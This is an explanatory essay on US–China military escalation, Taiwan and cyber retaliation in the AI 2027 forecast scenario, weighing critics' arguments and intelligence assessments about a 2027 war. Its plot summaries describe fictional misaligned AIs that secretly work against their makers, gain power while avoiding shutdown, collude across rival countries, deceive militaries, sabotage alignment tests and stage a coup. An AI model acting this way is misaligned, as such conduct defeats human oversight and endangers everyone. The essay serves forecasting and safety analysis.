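# Military escalation, Taiwan and cyber retaliation in AI 2027's US–China story

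## What AI 2027 is and the terms its story uses

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, published it online on April 3, 2025. The story runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s, much of it month by month, and follows an American and a Chinese AI project as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Much of the plot concerns the rivalry between the two governments. China steals an American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both sides consider using force, but no war follows. Critics have objected to the absence of war, arguing that one side would have acted earlier or more forcefully.

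### Authors and method

Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who in 2021 wrote a rougher scenario that anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen did AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable. Their expertise lies in AI and forecasting more than in Chinese politics or military planning. The AI Futures Project acknowledged "We aren't China experts" when it reviewed the story's accuracy in August 2026.

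To write *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's authors started from the present, wrote the first few months, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over several times. They wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they recommend neither as a plan. In the online edition, they credit trend extrapolation, feedback from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises.

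In a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs and act out a crisis. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, a participant describes one such game, set in the world of the story and played by a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US President, another the chief of staff, a third the whole AI safety community, and the writer a rogue AI. For the military side of the story, these games probably matter more than the trend lines, since no trend line gives the odds of a blockade. They are useful for finding moves that nobody had thought of, but they are weaker evidence of what the leadership in Beijing would do, because the players are guessing at that too.

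AI 2027 also says that its forecast is less certain from 2027 on. Through 2026, it mostly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so errors in the forecast compound. AI 2027 says that progress from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at all tasks could be about five times slower or faster than it depicts. By October 2027, the story relies on guesses about the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The theft, the retaliation and the American plans for an attack all fall in 2027, within this less certain period.

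In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop. He added that any single detail will be unlikely. Showing that one move in the story is improbable is therefore a weak objection, because the authors already agree. A critic has to show that some other course of events was more likely.

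### The plot

In late 2025 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at AI research, and uses it to help develop its successors. China is falling behind, with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its leader nationalizes Chinese AI research, gathers the best researchers under the fictional company DeepCent, and sends most new chips to one protected site, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2.

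The theft helps DeepCent but does not close the gap. OpenBrain automates coding in March with Agent-3, and by September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals its makers did not intend, and it secretly works against them. Researchers notice signs of this, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo. DeepCent is two months behind when a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

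In the race ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own ends, officials give Agent-5 more and more authority, and Agent-5 makes a deal with China's equally misaligned AI. In 2030, the two AIs' joint successor wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to step back. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, absorbs most of its American rivals' computing power, and builds a superintelligence loyal to the committee. The United States then makes a deal with the weaker, misaligned Chinese AI, which gets resources in deep space in return for cooperating. The committee ends up with power over everyone's future and mostly uses it well.

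### How the story measures a lead

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. AI 2027 measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip of 2024. OpenBrain has 2.5 million of them in late 2025, and all of China has 3 million in mid-2026. By August 2027, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China holds 10 percent. Because compute consists of chips in buildings, an enemy can cut off the supply of chips or destroy the buildings.

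Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Agent-2's weights take up about three terabytes. The thieves copy them in pieces, roughly 4 percent from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. Stolen weights are of limited use without the chips to run many copies of the model, which is the main reason DeepCent still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace six months after the theft. Algorithmic secrets can also be stolen. Many are ideas simple enough to pass on in conversation, so a single spy can keep leaking them after the weights are secure.

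The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so it does in one week the research that would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which the authors treat as about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from growth in compute, so a multiplier of 10 in June 2027 makes overall progress only about 5 times faster.

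By August the multiplier is 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent. At 25, a company does about four years of unaided algorithmic research in two months, so a lead that would once have meant little begins to look strategic. But AI 2027 notes that a project that goes a hundred times faster also runs into diminishing returns a hundred times sooner, so a long lead in research time need not mean an equally long lead in what the AIs can do.

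A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough for one country to impose its will on a rival. In the story, for example, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead would let them use cyberwarfare to leave an opponent blind and defenseless. The AI Futures Project expects the leading country to gain such an advantage by default, and concludes that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender."

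### Kinds of attack, and of protection

Sabotage is open or covert damage to a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means. In the slowdown ending, for instance, DeepCent has to test a dataset many times over because American hackers might corrupt its training data, and this delays it even when the data are clean. A kinetic strike is a physical attack, for example with missiles or drones. AI 2027 imagines weapons for 2028 that include small autonomous drones, which a few spies could smuggle in and launch at data centers from several kilometers away.

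A hardened data center is protected against attackers with the resources of a state. One common measure is air-gapping, or cutting the site's outside network connections, which the CDZ combines with strict internal barriers. AI 2027 compares security using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. In early 2026 OpenBrain is at level 2, enough to stop low-priority attacks by capable hackers, but defense against states takes level 4 or 5.

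Hardening has drawbacks. OpenBrain cannot cut all its links, because data centers that train one model together must exchange weights quickly. China avoids much of this problem by concentrating its effort at a single site, but this gives an enemy one obvious target, and an air gap does not protect against missiles.

Preventive action means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, China might damage an American data center in 2026 because it fears American dominance in 2028. A preemptive attack responds to a danger believed to be immediate. China might fire first because it sees American bombers loading and expects them within hours. Writers on AI rivalry do not always distinguish the two terms, but the difference affects how a government weighs the choice. A preemptive attacker thinks war is coming anyway, while a preventive attacker starts a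 fight that might never have happened, based on a forecast, when it nearly always seems possible to wait for better evidence. The dispute over the absence of war in the story is mostly about preventive action.

### Taiwan and its chip plants

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those Nvidia designs. In the AI Futures Project's story, it still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips in August 2027, while China's domestically made chips are about three years behind. The American lead in compute therefore depends on factories on an island that Beijing claims and that is within range of its missiles. China can try to interrupt that supply if it cannot match it, but this would also hurt Chinese companies, which in the story use Taiwanese chips too, some legally imported and some smuggled.

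China could use three levels of force against Taiwan. The mildest is a quarantine, in which China polices the island's traffic. Its coast guard might stop freighters for customs checks and turn some back, which Beijing would call law enforcement. TSMC could keep making chips, but China would have a say in which cargoes got through. In a blockade, warships and military aircraft keep ships and planes away from the island. This would hold up chip exports as well as the fuel and materials the plants need to keep running. An invasion lands troops on the island and puts the plants in the middle of a war. Chinese officials in the story raise both blockade and invasion as early as mid-2026.

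### How the dates stand in late 2026

How long either government would have to act depends on when this kind of AI arrives, and the authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When the story came out, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to take over AI research from humans will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

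Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on the pace of work at the AI company Anthropic. They read it as showing that AI help now speeds up progress there by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 percent. The delays now on offer would change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run sets dangerous capabilities back by two or three days. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months.

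Events in China are behind the story's schedule. In its August 2026 review, the AI Futures Project judged that the step it called "China Wakes Up" had not yet happened, because news of a merger of the Chinese AI projects would probably have leaked by then. It still considered the story's figure for China's share of world compute, 12 percent, reasonable. If both judgments still hold, an American president who ordered cyberattacks after a theft in early 2027 would be targeting several companies with ordinary data centers rather than one sealed site.

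## How the authors keep the US–China rivalry short of war

US and Chinese officials in AI 2027 discuss using military force from mid-2026 onward. They draw up plans and move forces into position, but the only actions they take against each other are theft, hacking and trade restrictions. These are their moves up to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings:

| Date | United States | China |
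|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Maintains export controls on AI chips | Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan; spies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights |
| February 2027 | President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent; military moves forces around Taiwan | Steals Agent-2; military moves forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | Tightens chip controls; asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers; gives close allies limited access to Agent-3 in case of conflict | Hawks urge action against Taiwan; doves propose another theft; diplomats seek an arms control treaty and fail |
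| October 2027 | Officials and executives hear that stopping DeepCent would probably take kinetic strikes | Joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause; propaganda bots stir up American opposition to AI |

### Up to the October vote

Party members first bring up a blockade or invasion of Taiwan as a way to cancel out the West's advantage in chips, but the leadership focuses on stealing OpenBrain's model weights instead. China's cyber forces expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. The leaders therefore debate whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

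The retaliatory American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage, since 40 percent of China's AI compute is by then in the hardened CDZ. The President does not follow up with anything harsher. Both countries move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, but neither uses them. In a note, the AI Futures Project suggests that an arms buildup around Taiwan might already have been the President's most pressing crisis that month when the theft happened.

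By August the mood in Washington is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War, and defense officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The White House's options start with tighter chip controls and wiretaps on OpenBrain's staff. If the American lead is threatened, the White House could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centers. Physical attacks on Chinese data centers are the "final option." Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty, since large data centers are hard to hide and nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but the administration would rather extend its lead on its own.

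China's position worsens in the same month. The wiretaps expose its last spy at OpenBrain, and the new chip controls will probably widen the gap. Its leaders discuss their options more urgently than the Americans do. Even the doves' proposal might involve physically infiltrating an American data center.

Strikes come up again in October, in the argument over Agent-4. Those who want to keep using it argue that DeepCent is only two months behind, so OpenBrain will lose its lead if it slows down, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. Strikes are therefore discussed as something the United States might need in order to slow down without losing its lead, and those who dismiss them use that as a reason to keep racing.

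### The race ending

In November 2027 DeepCent falls three months behind. The General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let the United States easily bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions", which AI 2027 does not specify, in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them.

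Agent-5 has offered to help with military research and to carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. By December it advises the most powerful people in Washington. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it prefers to gain power slowly through existing institutions because people could still unplug it and they have nuclear weapons. AI 2027 explains in a note that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose only a tiny share of the resources in space by waiting a few years.

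In early 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building advanced drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces.

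Some of the proposed weapons would be very destabilizing, such as a fleet of a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. A country with such a fleet might hope to escape retaliation after a first strike. But the arms race also gives the AIs the industry they need, and a war would put that industry at risk. By the end of 2028 the new factories produce a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity goes into building more.

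In 2029 the two governments agree, after much AI-assisted debate, to end the buildup. They replace both AIs, under international monitoring, with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves the two misaligned AIs, which compromised because, as the AI Futures Project puts it, "they didn't want to have to fight each other." The treaty prevents a war between the two countries, but it also removes the last rival that might have stopped the AIs from killing everyone the following year.

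### The slowdown ending

OpenBrain loses its lead when it shuts down Agent-4, and by December 2027 it and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability. But OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, and since AIs do all the research in both countries, China cannot count on brilliant human researchers to make up the difference. China fears that the American lead will become insurmountable, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. AI 2027 adds that the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway," and cites the report behind MAIM, the idea that states will deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

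Diplomats discuss going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two projects into an international one, and setting up a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries have already worked on technical means of enforcing an agreement, but neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced the technology would stop the other from cheating. The two countries take none of these options. The United States tightens its export controls again and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware that, among other things, tracks their location.

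In February 2028 the President consults Safer-3, a new OpenBrain model that is better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task. It describes three strategies. The United States could hold back and let China overtake it. It could race until it could crush China militarily or destroy it from within "without firing a shot." Or it could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted. Safer-3 warns that racing might provoke war, possibly nuclear war, and that China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race anyway, under the slogan "We win, they lose." He hopes that China will not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear.

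This is arguably the most reckless decision in either ending. By May both countries' factories are turning out robots, drones and missiles, and the Pentagon has first claim on the American robots. At a summit in June, American diplomats say that DeepCent-2, China's new model, is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to a series of tests designed by an American AI, but they have their own older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

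In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, OpenBrain's superintelligence. It admits that it does not care about China and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. The AIs agree on a division that reflects their relative power, then draft a public treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. By August both countries are replacing their chips at the same pace, so neither can gain by backing out of the treaty, and the risk of war falls.

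The Chinese government does not last long after the peace. Pro-democracy protests break out around 2030, and China's own AIs sabotage the government's attempt to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The superintelligences in both countries had planned this for years. Other countries go through similar events and join a world government that the United States controls under the United Nations' name.

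### Why nobody attacks

AI 2027 does not make a single, explicit argument for why war never breaks out. Readers have to piece the reasons together from the plot, notes and appendices. Together, these reasons make a fairly strong case, though it is stronger for some months than for others.

In AI 2027, theft gives China a less dangerous way to keep up than an attack. After stealing Agent-2, China stays two or three months behind for most of 2027. A member of the team told a reader online that it had been a toss-up whether China would also steal a later model. The team settled on a single theft because OpenBrain and the security agencies could quickly make another one much harder, and because China was already so close behind that it would gain too little to justify another attempt. This reasoning applies even more strongly to an attack on Taiwan or on American data centers, which could start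 a war with a nuclear power. The reasoning weakens in August 2027, when China loses its last spy and the gap starts to look permanent.

Leaders also understand the danger late. In May 2027 most politicians and government employees still underestimate the pace of progress, and in August, when the White House asks for a strike plan, officials still find superintelligence hard to take seriously. Either government therefore has only a few months to become convinced that a preventive war is worth starting. The short period also makes a war for some other reason less likely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls it "pretty reasonable" to have assumed a low probability of an unrelated conflict when many people expected AI to take off in 2027. That assumption became harder to defend as forecasts slipped toward the 2030s, but it looks better again now that the AI Futures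 Project has moved its own forecast back toward 2027.

Before the AIs take over diplomacy, each government can also believe that waiting is better. The Americans are ahead, so delay seems to favor them, and they have no need to bomb a rival they expect to beat. China can hope for a treaty, which would protect it with far less harm than a war. But the Americans have little reason to grant one as long as they expect to win.

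AI 2027 has a better explanation for the lack of war once the AIs are in charge of diplomacy. The AIs want resources and time, which a war could take from them, and they can make agreements that human governments cannot. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project describes how such an agreement would work without either side having to trust the other. The two sides jointly design an AI that will always enforce the treaty, then gradually replace their existing AIs with it. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's infrastructure. Hiding a data center later on would be just as risky, because the cheater's own systems would be obliged to search for it and expose it.

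This mechanism requires a reliable way to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, which the authors say is impossible today. It also arrives late in the story. People fail to reach an agreement by themselves in August, November and December 2027 and again in June 2028, and AIs produce both of the treaties that succeed. Until then, peace depends on China's hope of catching up or negotiating, and on American confidence.

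### "War, a deal, or effective surrender"

The AI Futures Project's summary of AI 2027 gives war as one of three ways the race could end, yet neither of the story's endings contains one. Strictly speaking, this is consistent, because the group expects the countries that fall behind to push for a deal and writes only that without one they "may go to war" rather than effectively surrender. The summary gives no odds for the three outcomes. Both endings include a deal and something like a surrender. In the slowdown ending, China's government falls two years after signing the treaty, and in the race ending, both governments lose everything to the AIs.

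However, the summary's reasoning implies a serious risk of war at particular moments, which AI 2027 passes over quickly. In the race ending, the President turns down concessions in November 2027 from the General Secretary, who already fears that the Americans could overthrow him. China now has no deal and faces something close to surrender. The story then turns to Agent-5's rise in Washington and does not return to Beijing's choice. The gap is short because by early 2028 the Chinese AI has its own reasons to keep the peace and can influence its government.

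The gap in the slowdown ending is longer and harder to explain. China considers war in December 2027, has been preparing to invade Taiwan, and gets neither a slowdown nor a treaty until July. AI 2027 attributes the diplomatic deadlock to pride and distrust, but these would make war more likely, if anything. Its account of those months doesn't explain why China holds back while the President openly pursues victory. Perhaps China's leaders fear nuclear war, or perhaps DeepCent's models, which were already advising them by February, steer them away from war.

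The slowdown ending avoids war partly because the authors were looking for the most likely route from the October decision to a future in which humans stay in control, and a war in 2028 could easily have ruined that outcome. The peace in that ending is therefore weak evidence that they expect peace after a slowdown. They also explored many branches that they did not publish, and they invite critics to write their own, starting wherever the story first seems wrong to them.

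A story that always takes the most likely next step also tends to leave out wars, even when a war is fairly likely overall. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 15 percent chance of attacking at each of four tense moments in the slowdown ending: August 2027, December 2027, February 2028 and the failed summit in June. Peace is much more likely at each moment, so an author who always picks the most likely event will never write a war. But the chance of getting through all four without one is only about 52 percent (0.85⁴). A critic who thinks a war is about as likely as not and an author who writes a peaceful story could therefore agree about the risk at every step.

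### What the authors have said since

The clearest admission came in the same online reply about theft, where the team member called sabotage between the two projects somewhat under-explored. The team had assumed that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, but was quite unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If attackers did, the story could change quite a bit, with mutual sabotage slowing both projects. In the published story, the effects cancel out only in part, since by February 2028 American attacks and the precautions against them slow China's progress by 40 percent. Effective sabotage could make a war less likely by giving each government something to try before missiles, but it could also give each more to retaliate for.

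Scott Alexander discusses strikes more directly than the story does in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which gives his own opinions rather than the team's. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. If Russia had learned that America would have the bomb within a year, he argues, it could either have surrendered or made a desperate attempt to destroy the program. Superintelligence would give its first owner a similar advantage, perhaps including the power to change a rival's government without bloodshed. He suggests that if everyone could see that America would get there three months before China, China might consider something dramatic, possibly strikes on American data centers. He thinks that, at best, this danger would lead to a deal, and he leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

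In the published story, only the Americans ask for a plan to bomb data centers, while China's hawks consider action against Taiwan. Alexander's version is perhaps more natural, because the side that expects to lose has more reason to gamble. But the nuclear comparison partly supports the story. Alexander himself notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while America still had a monopoly on the bomb, and the government did not attack. The Soviet Union spied on the American bomb project, much as China spies on OpenBrain.

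The AI Futures Project's later argument about Taiwan mostly concerns why China stays behind. Many readers thought the story underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post, argues that the outcome depends on compute, and that TSMC belongs to the American sphere of influence because it relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. This is a good reason to expect China to lag as long as TSMC's plants keep running and shipping chips. It would also give a Chinese hawk a reason to stop them, and dependence on American equipment would not protect the plants from a blockade.

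The tabletop exercises run by Kokotajlo's team could provide better evidence about the risk of war. In the discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one commenter asked the team to release the rules or revise its compute forecast. If the team released the rules, outsiders could run the same crisis with people who know the Chinese leadership or have planned military operations, and see how often they choose war.

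## The case that war over Taiwan would come first

Critics who think the story should include a war over Taiwan give two reasons. Some expect AI to cause the war, because a Chinese government that feared losing the race would attack while it still could. Others think a war might start over nationalism or an election, and would disrupt the forecast even if AI played no part in Beijing's decision. The two arguments need different evidence. If China has no plan to invade, a war over nationalism or an election becomes less likely, but China could still decide to attack if it learned that an American company had automated AI research.

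### AI as China's reason to attack

Soon after the story came out, a reader, linwen, asked on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, why China would not invade Taiwan. Linwen thought an invasion was "extremely likely", especially if China's leaders were nervous that the United States would reach superintelligence first. Linwen argued that the Chinese would probably know about Agent-3, the model that automates coding in March 2027, and so would see how fast they were losing. The year 2027 is also the hundredth anniversary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and many analysts had already called it a dangerous year. Linwen noted that Taiwan's 2025 defense review had apparently chosen 2027 for a war game, and expected China to set up an attack in the spring.

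Another reader in the same discussion argued from China's chip shortage. If superintelligence is only a few years away, Chinese factories cannot make up for American export controls in time, and only a blockade of Taiwan would quickly even out the two countries' access to chips. A Chinese government that believed the story should therefore "probably blockade Taiwan tomorrow." Its main reason to hesitate would be the chance that superintelligence is further off and Chinese chipmakers will catch up without a war.

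A later forum post gave the fullest version, arguing that China should invade in the summer of 2026. The writer reasoned that by the time China can make enough good chips, the United States will have a robot army that can defend the Taiwan Strait cheaply. Taiwan also supplies American AI companies with much more than TSMC's chips, and each year of waiting lets those companies add perhaps $500 billion of equipment. The Communist Party might not stay in power in a world with very strong AI, and the next American president might be more willing than Donald Trump to fight for the island.

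The summer passed without an invasion. The writer had assumed that governments act as if they were rational and fully informed, but Beijing may not see AI as the writer did. It may also think an invasion would do China too much harm. Other readers replied that an invasion would probably destroy TSMC's plants, cut off a large part of China's trade, and push Japan and South Korea to rearm. One of them argued that leaders who believed AI was about to improve itself would bargain for more chips and spend more on their own AI industry. Linwen's version is harder to dismiss because it depends on China discovering something like Agent-3, and the spring of 2027 is still to come.

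A comment on *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why a discovery like that could matter. The commenter, who has relatives in Taiwan, had the impression from talking to Chinese nationals that China sees itself as rising and the United States as declining. On that view, China's chances improve if it waits, but a sudden surge in American or Taiwanese power might alarm it into invading sooner. An AI that did years of research in a couple of months would be such a surge, if Beijing recognized it in time.

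### War for other reasons

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues more modestly that there is a decent chance of war before either government takes advanced AI seriously. Its author is not a China expert and does not call war probable. China is building invasion barges that resemble the floating harbors of the 1944 Normandy landings, and it practices landings with civilian ferries. Its internal propaganda suggests that Taiwanese "provocations" could justify military action. Its leaders may also think that they have only a few years before slower growth and an aging population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi Jinping, who was 72 at the time of writing, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. These motives are unrelated to AI, but a war would still slow AI development by cutting off chips.

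*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a wider war, in which a conflict over Taiwan joins the ones in Ukraine and Iran. The author argues that Russia and China already coordinate against the United States, while American commitments in Europe and the Middle East keep it from concentrating on Asia. The United States has even moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf. A long war in Iran would therefore give China an opportunity. In the scenario that prompted the post, China takes Taiwan, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. The author presents this as one possible future and says it is open to doubt because an American victory in Iran would increase American control over the oil China needs.

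*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, had already argued that AI 2027 leaves out such shocks because of its step-by-step method. It compares the method to planning a building project without allowing for the usual accidents. Its examples of shocks include a war between a superpower and its neighbor, and it names Taiwan in a joking aside.

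*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this a general criticism of AI forecasting. It accepts that a model can reasonably leave out outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should clearly flag the omission and estimate the chance of such shocks if it is significant. The AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts did not mention a possible conflict. In another scenario the paper cites, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

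The complaint is fair, but how much it matters depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60 percent chance of taking over AI research by the end of 2028 if there is no war and 30 percent if there is one, and thinks war has a 20 percent chance. The overall probability is then 54 percent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30), so ignoring the war would make the forecast only six points too high. War would matter far more to a story about how many months one country leads another. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reruns the story's numbers with an invasion added. It cuts the period of American leadership to three months if China invades in March 2026 and steals Agent-2, or eight months if it invades that November.

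The critic who makes this complaint also says that anyone fairly confident the world will be well on its way to superintelligence before 2030 should discount it. Based on its latest forecast, the AI Futures Project is in that group.

### What the 2027 date means

Both arguments rely partly on 2027 as a year of danger in the Taiwan Strait, a date that comes mainly from statements by two American officials. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years, a period now called the "Davidson window." Two years later William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the United States knew from intelligence that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

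An order to be ready by a certain year is not a plan to attack in that year, as *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* also points out. In October 2026 General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said his forces were also still working toward 2027, but he called it a deadline for readiness and not a forecast of war, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony, so his continued use of the date is not independent evidence for it.

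In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 18, 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that China did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. They wrote that Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion would "carry a high risk of failure" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). They expected Beijing to keep trying to create the conditions for unification "short of conflict." A few months earlier, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a war for the island by 2027 and refining options to take it by "brute force." The two statements are compatible, because a military can prepare for a war that its government does not intend to start that year.

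The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) gave two reasons for caution about the US assessment. Its public version did not explain its reasoning, and it appeared as President Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone toward China. A skeptic could suspect that politics had softened it. In October, though, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported some of the reasoning. Two current officials, a former official and another person familiar with American thinking said that an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely. They cited delays in the PLA's preparations and Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

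These judgments count heavily against a planned invasion in 2027, and so against the second argument for that year. They are weaker evidence against linwen's argument, because the agencies were assessing the plans of a government that had not yet had the shock linwen describes, and a government can change its plans more quickly than it can change its army.

### Ships, exercises and purges

China's preparations are real and continuing. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*, points to civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armored vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a port, dozens of hardened air bases, and a fast-growing missile force that could be used to keep the United States out. Altman (2026), in *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, reported that Admiral Sam Paparo, the current American commander in the Pacific, said on December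 5, 2026, that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months.

Paparo avoids treating 2027 as a deadline. He said China has always kept itself ready for what it might call a "war of necessity," and its goal is to be ready for a "war of choice." The usual example of what would trigger a war of necessity is a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan. Readers of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* thought that China could already take the island, with heavy losses, and would go to war immediately if Taiwan declared independence. The distinction between necessity and choice probably helps the first argument. If Beijing came to believe that American superintelligence would end its rule, it might see war as a necessity, and the PLA's unfinished preparations would deter it less.

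American officials disagree about how China's training is going. One official quoted by The Straits Times said the exercises were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in previous years, recovered somewhat in 2026, and seem to have left Chinese officers dissatisfied. Paparo said the 2026 training was the largest China has ever held and that the 2025 training had set the previous record. The two may have been judging different things, since a large exercise isn't necessarily very threatening to Taiwan. The official also spoke around the start of October and could have missed much of the 2026 training, which Paparo said came late in the year.

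The purges are just as hard to interpret. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has reduced the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. The officials say the campaign is one reason the PLA got less done in 2025 than it had intended, but *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* repeats the suggestion that Xi was removing generals who weren't committed enough to the 2027 goal. Both could be true, because a purge can delay an invasion by a year or two and also remove the people most likely to advise against it.

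The war in Iran has so far not given China the opening that the same author feared. Paparo denied that the war had made China harder to deter, and said the United States had largely preserved its stock of anti-ship weapons, the most important kind in a fight over Taiwan. But he also said he needs Patriot and THAAD interceptors, and observers worry that the United States used many of both against Iran. China has been quickly adding the missiles that these interceptors are meant to shoot down, so the author's worry about overstretched missile defenses is still partly justified.

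### Relations between Washington and Beijing

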